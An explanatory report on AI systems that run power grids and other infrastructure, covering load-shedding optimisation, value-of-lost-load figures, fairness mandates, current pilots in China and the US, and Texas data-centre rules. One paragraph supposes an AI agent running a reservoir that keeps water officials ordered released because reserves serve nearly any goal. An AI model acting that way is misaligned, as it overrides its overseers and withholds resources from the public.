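# AI systems that run infrastructure: conflicts with governments over who gets scarce resources

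## What is the conflict, and how much infrastructure does AI run today?

The people who run electricity grids, water works and data centres must constantly forecast demand, decide which equipment runs and, in a shortage, choose who goes without. Companies and public bodies have begun to hand parts of this work to artificial intelligence. An *AI manager* is an AI system that decides, or recommends, how an infrastructure service runs and who receives how much of it. Its *owner* is the company or public body that deploys it and profits from it or answers for it. The *control-room staff* supervise it and can intervene. The exact goal its builders gave it matters little until there is a shortage, when a government may require something else.

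On a freezing evening, a hypothetical town's grid is 20 megawatts short. The operator must use *load shedding*, cutting off some users to keep the rest of the grid running, and can disconnect either of two districts. In the old district, 5,000 badly insulated homes draw 4 kilowatts each for electric heating. In the new district, 10,000 well-insulated homes draw 2 kilowatts each. Cutting off either district saves 20 megawatts. An AI manager set to disconnect as few customers as possible would cut off the old district. Under a government rule that protects people at risk from cold, the operator would cut off the new district instead, because its houses stay warm for a couple of hours without power and the old ones do not.

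The numbers are invented, but RAND, an American research institute, lists a version of the worry among the risks of AI on the grid: an AI system might well divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that would improve the grid's performance.

*Critical infrastructure* means services, such as electricity, on which so much else depends that their failure soon endangers the public. A system's *objective* is the quantity its builders have it maximise or minimise, which in the freezing town is the number of customers without power. The objective is a formula in conventional optimisation software and a score in a system that learns by trial and error. In a system based on a language model, it is a vaguer combination of an instruction in ordinary words and whatever tendencies training has left in the model.

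The number of disconnected customers is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which here is presumably that nobody comes to harm. Counting customers works well enough if a power cut harms each household about equally, but it fails in the freezing town because the houses differ. The rule about people at risk from cold is a *public mandate*, a legal or political requirement to serve certain human needs regardless of the system's own measure of success. If the control-room staff see the old district go dark and reconnect it, that is an *override*, a human decision that replaces or stops the system's decision. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists ways for people to override the system among the requirements of accountability, along with tamper-evident logs and clear boundaries of responsibility.

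An objective with more goals does not necessarily include the mandate. *电力如何被调度？* ("How is electricity dispatched?", 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 经济参考报, reports a talk by Long Yun of China Southern Power Grid's dispatch centre, who listed four things that grid dispatch must now deliver at once: security, balance between supply and demand, low carbon and economy. A system could pursue all four and still have no reason to spare the old district, because cutting 20 megawatts of demand restores the balance no matter whose demand is cut.

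### Three sources of conflict

An AI system that runs infrastructure can come into conflict with a government for three different reasons, and a district's power outage looks the same to people there whichever reason is behind it.

In the simplest case, the objective leaves out something people need. The builders of the software in the freezing town chose to have it count customers. That count doesn't include how fast each house cools, so the software treats all houses alike, even though nobody told it to ignore the cold. Al-Refai and colleagues call this kind of hazard a specification gap, a term from safety engineering for hazards that can do damage even when no component has failed.

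The owner's commercial interest may also differ from the public's. CCPIT's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) describes a Chinese factory manager who told an AI energy system that urgent orders were due the next afternoon, so it should put production first and charge the batteries in the morning while power was cheap. The system produced a complete schedule within seconds. The request was ordinary and legitimate, but if the grid ran short that afternoon and the city wanted the batteries' energy for homes, the system would keep it for the factory, as instructed. RAND expects energy companies to come under heavy pressure to use AI to cut costs. Its economist Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, a former energy executive, cites California's rolling blackouts and the energy trader Enron, neither of which required AI, as examples of what happens when regulation falls short.

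The remaining possibility is that the AI pursues goals of its own. The usual worry is about *instrumental goals*, such as staying switched on or holding spare resources, which help with almost any other aim. For example, an AI agent that runs a reservoir might keep water that officials had ordered it to release, because a full reservoir makes nearly every later target easier to meet. This example is hypothetical, and RAND's summary of the risks on the grid, which runs from cyberattacks to erratic decisions in a natural disaster, includes nothing like it.

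These conflicts can arise without any AI that has interests, either because a system's objective leaves something out or because its owner has a profit to protect. People often call them conflicts of interest between AI and the public, but taken literally, that phrase fits the owners, who have money at stake, and not the software in the freezing town, which is no better or worse off when the power goes out. An AI could itself be a party to a conflict of interest only if it had goals of its own, and even then one would have to show that having goals amounts to having interests.

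One way to separate the cases is to imagine a change of owner. If a public body with no shareholders owned the freezing town's system, the old district would still go dark, because the system would still count customers. If the city owned the factory's batteries, it would end the conflict by giving them a different instruction. If an agent hoards water because water is useful, a new owner may change nothing, and rewording the objective may not help much either, since a reserve is useful for nearly any objective.

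### Four degrees of control

How much this matters in practice depends on what the AI manager can do without a person. The table describes the 20-megawatt shortage under four degrees of control.

| Degree of control | What the AI manager does | What control-room staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts at noon that the evening will be 20 megawatts short | Work out the cuts and make them |
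| Advice | Proposes disconnecting the old district | Make their own decision and carry it out |
| Action after approval | Prepares the switching commands and sends them once a person confirms | Confirm or refuse |
| Closed-loop control | Disconnects the old district without asking | Watch, and override if they are quick enough |

Engineers have finer scales. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article from the German business publisher Haufe, cites a scale published in 2020 by the power engineering society of the German association VDE. It has six levels, from manual operation to full automation, and is based on the same questions of who triggers an action and who approves it.

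Al-Refai and colleagues describe the typical AI agent as running in a loop in which it observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a tool, updates its memory and starts again. Where approval is required, a person reviews the proposed action before the agent takes it. Closed-loop control omits this step, and they point out that errors can then accumulate from one round to the next and that some actions are irreversible.

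The word "agent" is a poor guide to how much control an AI system has. Haufe recommends looking at whether a system can only read data or also write it. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has presented an "AI agent" for grid control rooms, but in the pilots its press release mentions, the system has read-only access, so it is in effect an assistant. A pilot that sounds more modest, in the planning department of a German network operator, writes details from scanned documents into the planning data. China Southern Power Grid (2026) also uses "agent" for software that drafts a network planning report in ten minutes but does not control the flow of electricity.

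### Where present systems stand

Utilities use AI far more for planning than for running the grid from hour to hour. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70 percent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, 54 percent for grid development, and only 23 percent for daily operations. The 23 percent includes load forecasting, so the share that lets AI control equipment can be no higher than that and is probably much lower. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

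**Forecasting.** In July 2026 the operator of the Yalong River base in Sichuan, which combines 10 gigawatts of hydropower, wind and solar, launched an AI model for the whole complex. According to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), the platform handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading. The company reports that the model cuts the time needed to analyse river inflow and plan operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes, and makes inflow forecasts around 5 percent more accurate. *China launches first hydro-wind-solar integrated operation AI model* (Lin, 2026) adds that it forecasts inflow sixty days ahead instead of fifteen, and describes the link to real-time operating decisions as an aim. On this evidence Yalong belongs mainly under forecasting. A forecast can still affect who gets what, because an operator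 who expects two dry months will hold water back behind the dam.

**Advice.** Most of the American work is on systems that advise operators. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, is piloting a tool based on a language model to help staff review maintenance requests. Power plants and transmission lines have to come out of service from time to time, and staff must check every request because wrong or incomplete data can cause problems in real time, as Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. The tool looks for anomalies in new requests, works out which transmission paths a job would affect and recommends next steps based on established procedures and similar past cases. It bases its answers on documents it has looked up, a common precaution against language models making things up. The operators make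 the final decision.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon's cloud business to test AI tools in the laboratory's own control-room facility. The laboratory's announcement, carried by AZoM, lists optimising power shutoffs during wildfires among the possible uses. A wildfire shutoff cuts off people's power on purpose, so software that ranks the options helps decide who goes without, even if a person gives the order. Todd Hay, a data and software engineering researcher at the laboratory, says the aim is to turn complex information into something a human can use to make an informed decision. He also says that humans cannot operate at the speed of data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. These two statements are in tension, because nobody can approve a response to an event that is over that quickly. For the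 fastest events, the choice is between automatic action and none, and people can only set the rules in advance.

On 22 July 2026 the US Energy Department announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science. Several are on grid operations. POWER, a trade magazine, reports that nearly all the awards are for Phase I, which tests whether an approach can work. The project closest to control-room use is "From Static to Adaptive Grids: Autonomous Topology Control at Scale", led by Siemens Energy with partners including the utility in Orlando, Florida. Topology control means switching parts of the network in or out so that power takes a less congested route. The software will generate safe switching options and rank them by risk, technical constraints and the operators' preferences. Despite the title, a person will review each recommendation before any switching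 happens.

Control rooms in China already use AI advisory systems, including when the grid is under strain. On 6 August 2026 Hangzhou was in its 24th consecutive day of high heat, and the city's electricity demand had already broken its record three times that summer, reaching 24.85 gigawatts. *迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* ("Hangzhou gets an AI dispatcher for the summer peak"; 张, 张 and 张, 2026) reports that when a substation came close to overload, the shift leader typed the problem into a system that the local utility had built, and it produced a map of the load and a plan for supplying part of the area by another route. Her team then issued orders based on that plan, at least half an hour sooner, she says, than if they had worked it out by hand. The utility also claims that dispatch is now more than three times as efficient and supply capacity 18.2 percent larger, but there is no explanation of how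 it measured either figure. China Daily (2025) reports that a dispatcher in nearby Jiaxing used a similar assistant to deal with a fault hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025.

In Hangzhou, an AI system helped manage a grid through record demand. People gave the orders, but they did so "on the basis of" the system's plan. If staff nearly always follow its advice, the system's role is closer to control than the table suggests. The published accounts give no count of how often staff depart from that advice.

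**Action after approval.** The clearest case is a dispatch agent that the utility in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, has had on trial since February 2026. 李 (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”* ("Xiong'an has a smart power steward"), reports that it predicts the state of the grid up to 48 hours ahead. When several lines fail together, it drafts alternative plans for rerouting supply, scores them on factors such as the number of switches to operate and the risk to the grid, and recommends the best. This takes it no more than a minute, where dispatchers used to need hours. The developers wrote the dispatch safety rules into the system as *hard constraints*, which it may never violate, rather than as penalties to be weighed against other goals. Each instruction must then pass an automatic safety check and get a person's confirmation, and the system logs every step.

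Some researchers want to expand AI's role in stages. 朱 (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* ("New research proposes a framework for language-model agents in grid dispatch"), summarises a plan by a team at South China University of Technology. It starts with agents for single tasks such as forecasting or accident analysis, extends them to several control desks, and ends with a hierarchy of agents that carries out dispatch from end to end under human supervision. The team says the aim is not to replace dispatchers, though the last stage would leave them with a rather different job.

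The most familiar examples of closed-loop control by AI are in buildings. RAND describes AI that works like cruise control for commercial and industrial buildings, adjusting heating and cooling automatically. In RAND's model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, this more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by about 10 percent. The stakes in any single building are low, since a bad decision means a chilly office and somebody can turn the thermostat up.

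Public grids have closed loops too, and not all of them involve AI. On 6 September 2026 a fault hit a 10-kilovolt line in Shaoxing, in Zhejiang province. The utility's automation tried to isolate the faulty stretch, but the switch jammed. An older system would have stopped and waited for a crew. This one widened the isolated area on its own and carried on, according to the utility's own account, *开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网“自愈”能力再升级*, "Automatic isolation even when a switch jams" (朱 and 钱, 2026). The account does not call the system AI, and what it describes reads like a chain of fixed rules. Machines were already switching customers' supply without human approval. AI makes their next action harder to predict, because people can read a fixed rule beforehand and cannot do the same with a trained model.

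Outside the grid, the strongest claims concern Kunlun, a large model run by the state oil company China National Petroleum Corporation. According to China Daily's *AI rewiring how China's energy is managed* (2026), Kunlun plans and executes tasks autonomously across the production line, in 152 applications. But the applications the article describes are things like faster computation for oil and gas exploration and warnings of drilling risks, neither of which determines who receives fuel.

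The most autonomous grid case reported in 2026 is probably a pilot in Xinchang County, also in Zhejiang. State Grid's provincial company used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. On 12 June, solar panels produced so much power in the strong sun that it began to flow backwards through the local network. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the agent "instantly responded", ending the reverse flow by issuing commands to halt hydropower units and automatically changing how five lines were operating. The company says local use of renewable energy has risen by about 32 percent from the year before, and it plans to extend the system within the province.

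Xinhua Silk Road does not mention whether a dispatcher confirmed the commands. If one did, Xinchang is in the same position as Xiong'an. If nobody did, a learning system has run part of a public grid in closed loop, which none of the American projects attempts. It is also unclear what the agent's score rewarded, and therefore what its objective was. The agent was managing a surplus and no household lost power, but it still chose between suppliers by stopping the hydropower units while the solar panels kept feeding the grid.

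## How does an automated system decide who goes without in a shortage?

Power stations must generate as much electricity as customers are using at each moment. If demand stays above supply, equipment starts to disconnect itself to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out a whole region. Load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers, prevents this. The size of the shortage determines how much to cut, but an automated system can choose which customers lose supply only if somebody has given it a way to compare one customer's loss with another's.

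The usual measure is the *value of lost load*, the estimated cost, per unit of electricity, of leaving a given user without supply. The unit is normally the megawatt-hour (MWh), one megawatt for one hour. Once every user has a value, the choice becomes a short optimisation problem:

minimise Σ vᵢuᵢ, subject to Σ (dᵢ − uᵢ) ≤ S and 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the power that user i needs, uᵢ is the part of it that goes unserved, vᵢ is the user's value of lost load and S is the available supply. The system looks for the cuts that lose the least total value while keeping consumption within supply. Real versions add limits on power lines and generators. Without those limits, the solution is to cut the user with the lowest value first and move on to the next only when the first has been cut off completely.

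### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital needs 10 megawatts (MW), homes need 60 and a data centre needs 50, but supply is only 100, which leaves a shortfall of 20. The value of lost load is $30,000 per MWh for the hospital, $5,000 for the homes and $8,000 for the data centre. The system cuts the homes' supply by the full 20 MW because they have the lowest value, at a cost of $100,000 an hour.

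If a public mandate protects homes, the data centre has to lose the 20 MW instead, at a cost of $160,000 an hour. By the system's own measure, the mandate adds $60,000 an hour, and this difference shows how far the mandate conflicts with the system's objective. The difference grows as the shortage deepens. If supply falls to 60 MW, the system without a mandate turns off every home and leaves the data centre at full power, at a cost of $300,000 an hour. Under the mandate, the data centre shuts down and the homes lose only 10 MW, which costs $450,000 an hour, or $150,000 more.

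In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this gap the price of fairness and calculate it as (U − F)/U, where U is the outcome of the most efficient plan and F is the outcome of the fair one. With 100 MW of supply, the efficient plan delivers power worth $900,000 an hour and the mandated plan $840,000, so the price of fairness is just under 7 percent. An opponent of the mandate could compare the costs of the cuts instead and say, just as correctly, that the mandate makes the shortage 60 percent more expensive.

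"Fair" can also mean several things. De Carvalho and colleagues explain that under a proportional rule, users share a burden according to their size. In the example, this would take 1.7 MW from the hospital. A threshold rule can protect the worst-off until doing so reduces efficiency too much, and then prioritize efficiency again. Somebody has to choose between such rules before the system can be programmed.

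### Three ways to write in the mandate

One option is to add a penalty to the objective for every MWh cut from homes. The system then values each MWh for homes at $5,000 plus the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $3,000 to put homes above the data centre's $8,000. A $4,000 penalty protects the homes by raising their value to $9,000. But if the data centre takes on urgent work and its value rises to $10,000, the system cuts the homes again. Any fixed penalty can fail this way if another user's value rises high enough. If users report their own values, the data centre's owner also has a reason to exaggerate.

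The builders can instead set a hard constraint that the hospital and the homes must receive their full 70 MW, whatever value is assigned to the data centre. If supply falls to 60 MW, no plan can meet that constraint, so the software reports that the problem has no solution, just when the control room most needs one. A carelessly written constraint can have a worse result. If it covers only the homes, because the builders assumed that the hospital's high value would protect it, the software can solve the problem at 60 MW by giving the homes all the power and cutting off the hospital.

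With a strict priority order, the system serves the hospital first, then the homes, then the data centre, and moves down the list only when it has fully supplied the user above. At 60 MW, the hospital gets 10, the homes get 50 and the data centre gets nothing. This rule always produces an answer, and no price can override the order. Its weakness is that it never makes trade-offs, so it takes the data centre's last megawatt before cutting power to any home, even if that megawatt keeps the hospital's patient records online.

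| Rule | Supply 100 MW, data centre at $8,000 | Supply 100 MW, data centre at $10,000 | Supply 60 MW, data centre at $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | Homes lose 20 | Homes lose 20 | Homes lose all 60 |
| $4,000 penalty on cutting homes | Data centre loses 20 | Homes lose 20 | Data centre loses 50, homes lose 10 |
| Hard constraint for hospital and homes | Data centre loses 20 | Data centre loses 20 | No solution |
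| Strict priority order | Data centre loses 20 | Data centre loses 20 | Data centre loses 50, homes lose 10 |

Designers can combine these methods. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, uses an objective that adds the cost of generation to the total load shed multiplied by a very large weight. Without a large weight, the program might cut people off to avoid the cost of running an expensive power station. The weight is the same everywhere, so no area counts for more than another in the objective.

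Hard constraints provide the protection. One caps the share of its demand that any area can lose, so that critical users keep some supply. Another prevents any area from losing much more than the average share, and a third limits the difference between any two areas. A fourth kind covers characteristics such as age, income and housing type. Each area gets a score between 0 and 1 for each characteristic. The program multiplies that score by the share of demand the area loses, and the total across all areas must stay below a limit.

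Which areas the constraint protects depends on how those scores are coded. None of the numbers is negative, so the total stays small only if the areas with high scores lose little. The constraint therefore protects the poor if a score of 1 means a poor area, but it protects the rich if someone has coded the same data so that 1 means a high income, and the formula doesn't show which coding was used.

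Solving the full problem can take too long in an emergency, when operators may have only milliseconds or seconds. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict which constraints will restrict the solution. The program drops the rest and solves a much simpler set of equations in milliseconds. They tested this in simulation on a toy network and a standard 73-node test grid. If the neural network wrongly predicts that a mandated fairness constraint won't matter, the program leaves it out, so a limit that was absolute in the original problem now depends on a prediction. An operator who wanted a guarantee would have to check each answer against the full list of constraints before acting on it.

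### Where the values come from

The value of lost load has no market price, since customers almost never buy protection from a single outage. *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), which the consultancy Brattle prepared for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes four ways to estimate it. Researchers can ask customers about hypothetical outages, observe what they spend on protection such as backup generators, work from economic statistics, or collect data on costs after real outages. Each method has its own biases, and the results depend heavily on which one is used.

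Brattle chose to survey households and businesses. It asked households to imagine a company that could supply backup power during one particular outage for a one-off fee, and whether they would buy it at a given price. It then tried a higher or lower price depending on the answer. It took businesses through items such as lost operations and spoiled materials, then asked them directly what an outage would cost. Households would pay about $7 on average to avoid an hour without power. The average home uses 1.8 kilowatts, so this comes to $3,964 per MWh. The figure for medium and large businesses was $22,721 per MWh.

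The average for the whole region, weighted by each group's electricity use, was $35,685 per MWh for a one-hour outage, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about $25,000 to $53,000. The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted the analysis on 29 August 2024, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. ERCOT recommended the average for planning, to help show whether extra capacity is worth the money, but did not propose using the group figures to choose whom to cut off. If an AI manager did use them that way, it would cut off homes before factories, and reversing that order would require a penalty of more than $18,757 per MWh on cutting homes.

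The average is high because the figure for small businesses is $666,907 per MWh. A small business reports losing $1,268 in an hour's outage but uses hardly more electricity than a home, so its loss per MWh is very large. Dividing losses by electricity use also affects the figures for homes, which matters for fairness.

Suppose that every household in the freezing town would pay the same $7 to avoid an hour without power. The value of lost load is then $1,750 per MWh in the old district and $3,500 in the new one, because each old house draws 4 kilowatts and each new one 2. A system that minimises lost value will cut off the old district first. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, warns of this outcome on the grounds that AI systems have no human ethics, and it lists "unethical or illegal decision-making by the model"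 among the risks. A formula that looks neutral could produce this outcome without anyone intending it. The ethical mistake would be measuring lost value per MWh, and a conventional program with the same formula would make it too.

Willingness to pay also favours people with money. Take two households that would suffer equally from an hour without heating. One can spare $20 to avoid it and the other only $5. If their homes use the same amount of electricity, a system that minimises lost value cuts off the poorer household because it counts that as the smaller loss. Brattle acknowledges that lower stated values may reflect a lower ability to pay. It adds that households in poorer areas are less likely to have batteries, so the people with the lowest stated values may also be least able to cope with an outage.

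Medical need shows up only weakly in the survey. Households with health needs that require power would pay more than others to avoid short outages, but about the same as everyone else to avoid long ones. People who work from home every day would pay more whatever the outage's length. A system that used these answers to set priorities in a long outage would put a home office ahead of a home with medical equipment.

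The cost figures for hospitals are also odd. Brattle groups hospitals with fire stations, police stations and critical water works, and these customers reported an average cost of $3,680 per outage, compared with $50,180 in the sector that includes refineries and data centres. Costs per outage don't directly give a ranking per MWh. But the survey asked organisations for their own costs, and harm to patients doesn't fit well under lost revenue or spoiled goods. Anyone who assigns a hospital $30,000 per MWh, as in the worked example, has probably made a moral judgement and then expressed it as a price.

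By the survey's values, one long outage also costs less than many short ones. Households would pay $7 to avoid one hour without power and $31 to avoid sixteen. If the grid is short for sixteen hours, leaving one district dark throughout would cost $31 per home. Cutting power to sixteen similar districts for an hour each would cost $7 per home, or $112 for one home in each district. A system that followed these values would leave the same people in the cold all day unless somebody added a rule requiring the cuts to rotate.

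### How real rules rank users

The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) sets out Britain's rule for a prolonged shortage, which hardly uses prices. It aims to share the available power equally, as far as is practicable, while keeping a list of protected sites supplied for as long as possible. Everyone else belongs to one of 18 load blocks, each with about 5 percent of demand, and the blocks lose power in turns of about three hours. In the most likely kind of emergency, they go in alphabetical order. If block K was the last to lose power this time, block L will be the first next time.

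The protected sites fall into four tiers:

- Tier 0 is the energy system's own critical equipment.
- Tier 1 is major hospitals.
- Tier 2 includes emergency control rooms, essential water works, prisons, large care homes and data centres that are vital to essential services.
- Tier 3 is heavy industry, such as steel and glass, where repeated cuts would cause damage worth at least a tenth of the site's fixed assets or keep it out of service for more than 12 hours.

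Private homes have no tier. National Grid, which runs networks in Britain, tells customers that homes take their turn in the rota even if someone living there is on the Priority Services Register, the list of people who may need extra help in a power cut. A house with medical equipment can therefore lose power while a glassworks keeps enough to protect its furnaces.

Part of the reason is that a site normally needs its own circuit, or one that supplies very little else, to qualify for protection, and a house shares its circuit with the neighbours. Where the switches control only whole circuits, a mandate to protect one household means protecting its neighbours too. A site must also show that standby generators cannot keep its essential service going, although the top two tiers may be exempt from this.

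Suppose the hospital in the worked example is on the protected list and the data centre is not. Over a long shortage, the homes and the data centre would each lose about 18 percent of their supply, at an average cost of roughly $127,000 an hour. That is between the $100,000 cost of the cheapest plan and the $160,000 cost of the mandate to protect homes.

An AI manager could optimise little in a rota. It could forecast the shortage more accurately and so disconnect fewer blocks, but it would still have to disconnect them in alphabetical order. Even the faster industry procedure for organising a rota, used for shortfalls within the day, needs at least eight hours' warning. *Grid Code GC0176 Authority decision* (2026), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, describes a scheme that holds back four of the 18 blocks for emergency disconnections and leaves the other 14, with 70 percent of demand,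 available for the rota.

The British code gives no ranking for the worst shortages. If there isn't enough power even for the protected sites, the UK Government leaves the cuts to the network operators' discretion, with priority for preserving life and preventing disasters. This is the case where the hard constraint has no solution. An AI manager with authority over the cuts would need an instruction for this case, and "use discretion" is hard to turn into a formula.

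Brattle reports that operators in Texas could cut off large users connected directly to the high-voltage network but generally don't, even in long and deep shortages, because their procedures concentrate on the local networks. Those users account for 58 percent of the electricity that large businesses consume. The practice amounts to an informal priority order with the largest users near the top. Nobody had to assign those users a high value to produce it, so the vᵢ in a formula would not show it.

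### Written values and human discretion

Defenders of automated allocation can argue that it makes these decisions easier to challenge. A program with an explicit objective contains a number for each user, or a limit for each group, and a regulator can read it, dispute it and run the program again with a different one. A dispatcher who decides under pressure leaves no such record of how much each neighbourhood counted. If software values a home at $5,000 and a data centre at $8,000, homeowners have specific figures to dispute.

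The argument is good for programs like that of Zhou and colleagues, where every weight and limit appears in the formula. It is weaker for systems that have learned their behaviour from data, because these may contain no line that gives the value of a home. CSIS notes that AI systems for real-time decision support count as black boxes, and that operators find it hard to verify their output before acting on it. Replacing a dispatcher who keeps no record of her reasons with such a system gains very little, since she can at least be asked for them afterwards.

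Publishing the values also matters, because the public can't inspect a value that only the owner can see, just as it can't inspect a dispatcher's instinct. Research has been slow to address this. De Carvalho and colleagues find that studies of fair schemes seldom calculate the price of fairness. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) criticizes the lack of a transparent indicator of how equitably an operator sheds load, and proposes one based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to compare how the cuts fall on different parts of the grid.

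With a measure like this, a regulator could test even an opaque system in a way that nobody can test a human dispatcher. RAND wants regulators to set up sandboxes where companies try out AI before it reaches the grid. In a sandbox, a regulator could run a system through thousands of simulated shortages and count how often each district loses power. The count would show whether old, badly insulated districts lost power too often, even if nobody could find the reason in the code.

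## Who gives way when data centres and households need the same electricity?

A data centre can come into conflict with households even without an AI manager, because both draw power from the same grid. The data centre's owner has an interest in the conflict because it loses money whenever the servers stop. The AI models on those servers are not a party to it, and the same dispute would arise over the data centres that mine cryptocurrency instead.

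### The duty to serve

A local electricity network is normally a monopoly, because a second set of wires down every street would be wasteful. In return, the law in many places gives the utility a *duty to serve*, which means it must supply everyone in its area who asks and can pay, on fair terms, and may not treat similar customers differently. The duty protects households on remote or poor streets that the company would rather not connect.

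It protects a data centre in the same way. If a company asks for 300 megawatts (MW), the utility can charge it for new lines and make it wait until they are ready. But the utility generally can't refuse on the grounds that the neighbours would prefer to keep the power or that heating seems more important than computing.

The duty can't guarantee power that doesn't exist, though, so in a shortage the utility has to give some customers less than they need. Fair terms might then mean that everyone loses the same share, or that the newest and largest customers give way because the grid would have had enough without them.

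### What Texas law allows

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecast that demand would grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. Demand had peaked at 86 GW in 2024. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites this forecast as background to Senate Bill 6, which became law that year. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, new connection standards apply to any customer whose new or expanded connection would take a single site above 75 megawatts (MW), a threshold the regulator may lower. At the Texas average of 1.8 kilowatts per home, 75 MW would supply about 42,000 homes.

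The law covers large users in general, not only data centres, and creates several ways to reduce their demand.

| Method | Which loads | When | Who gives the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use backup or cut demand | Sites above 75 MW whose backup generators can meet at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used all available market services, except those that steady the grid's frequency | ERCOT directs the utility, which directs the customer |
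| Load shedding | Customers that joined the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial and gas sites | When utilities are cutting off customers who have not agreed to it | The utility, which confers with the customer if feasible |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of 75 MW or more | When ERCOT expects an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | ERCOT |
| Conditions on sharing a site with a power station | New large loads beside certain existing power stations | During events that the regulator specifies | Depends on the regulator's conditions |

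Data centres with backup generators could give way before any household does, because ERCOT can order them to start their generators or reduce their demand as soon as its market services run out. The customer chooses which to do, so the computing may not stop at all. But the law permits ERCOT to give the order without requiring it to, and the provision doesn't cover a data centre whose generators could meet only 49 percent of its demand. Emissions limits also still apply, so a site that has used up its permitted hours of diesel generation would have to reduce its computing instead.

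The load-shedding provision matters most to households because it applies when homes may already be losing power. Brattle found that Texas operators have usually spared the largest users. Utilities must now have a plan for cutting off new ones, and must install any necessary equipment before those customers connect. However, the provision doesn't require utilities to cut off data centres before homes, so a utility could comply and still black out a residential district first.

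The paid service suits a forecast cold spell, but not the sudden failure of a power station. It excludes users who already cut their demand when wholesale prices rise, presumably because ERCOT would otherwise pay for reductions that would have happened anyway.

### From the law to the rules

In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved Batch Zero, a process for studying large connection requests together instead of one at a time. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) explains that the study will give many data centres two limits. A data centre may draw power up to the lower limit without having to respond to ERCOT's dispatch instructions. The upper limit is the most power it has requested.

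Suppose a company wants 300 MW and the study finds room for 100. The company can settle for 100, add its own generators, or draw up to 300 if it agrees to follow ERCOT's dispatch instructions at all times, including instructions to use less. Under the last option, ERCOT's dispatch software would treat 200 MW of the company's demand rather like a power station that it can turn up and down. ERCOT would decide every day, not only in emergencies, how much of that 200 MW the company can use.

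The regulator has also had to deal with data centres that stop drawing power from the grid without being asked. When the grid's voltage dips briefly, a data centre may switch to its own backup to protect its computers. If several do this at once, a large part of demand disappears, and the grid suddenly has too much power. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, reports that in July the regulator adopted rules on riding through disturbances, which means staying connected during them. The regulator's staff warned that the danger increases with every large computing load that joins the grid.

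A separate rule, published by the Texas Secretary of State, covers data centres that share a site with a power station. ERCOT has 120 days to study a plan for a shared site, and the regulator then has 60 days to decide. By law, the plan goes ahead if the regulator misses its deadline. In July the regulator approved a data centre beside a wind farm, on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. The order also limits the data centre's participation in programmes that pay users to reduce demand. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, notes that the order could become a template for others.

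The fees were harder to agree on. Boldt (2026) explains in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* that the regulator's draft standards of March 2026 included a non-refundable connection fee of $50,000 per MW. The developer of a 1 GW data centre would have paid $50 million, on top of deposits, study fees and the direct costs of connecting. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the regulator dropped the fee from the final version in September and gave developers more time to meet their deadlines for starting up.

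### The pause of August 2026

By then most of the projects could not connect anyway. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the regulator and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection, and to approve no more until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what developers must disclose, including their expected power and water use, public subsidies, owners and plans to limit noise. Abbott wrote that the state's top priority was "to protect Texans’ safety and quality of life".

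Governor Abbott's directive applies to data centres of any size and type in ERCOT's queue, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). It may not apply to data centres in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to those that run entirely on their own generators without connecting to ERCOT's grid. ERCOT responded more narrowly. It postponed Batch Zero and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

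The Texas grid connection queue contained requests for 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centres. That is more than five times the state's record demand of 91 GW, set on 22 July (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). But a request costs far less than a data centre. Some developers apply in several places for a project they intend to build once, so Senate Bill 6 makes them disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The regulator's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that much of the load would never come.

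ERCOT's own sorting of projects in September supports him. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, with 66.4 GW of demand, in the most advanced group and 158, with 127.9 GW, in a group for further study. ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with 302.2 GW, from Batch Zero. Even the most advanced group would add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's record.

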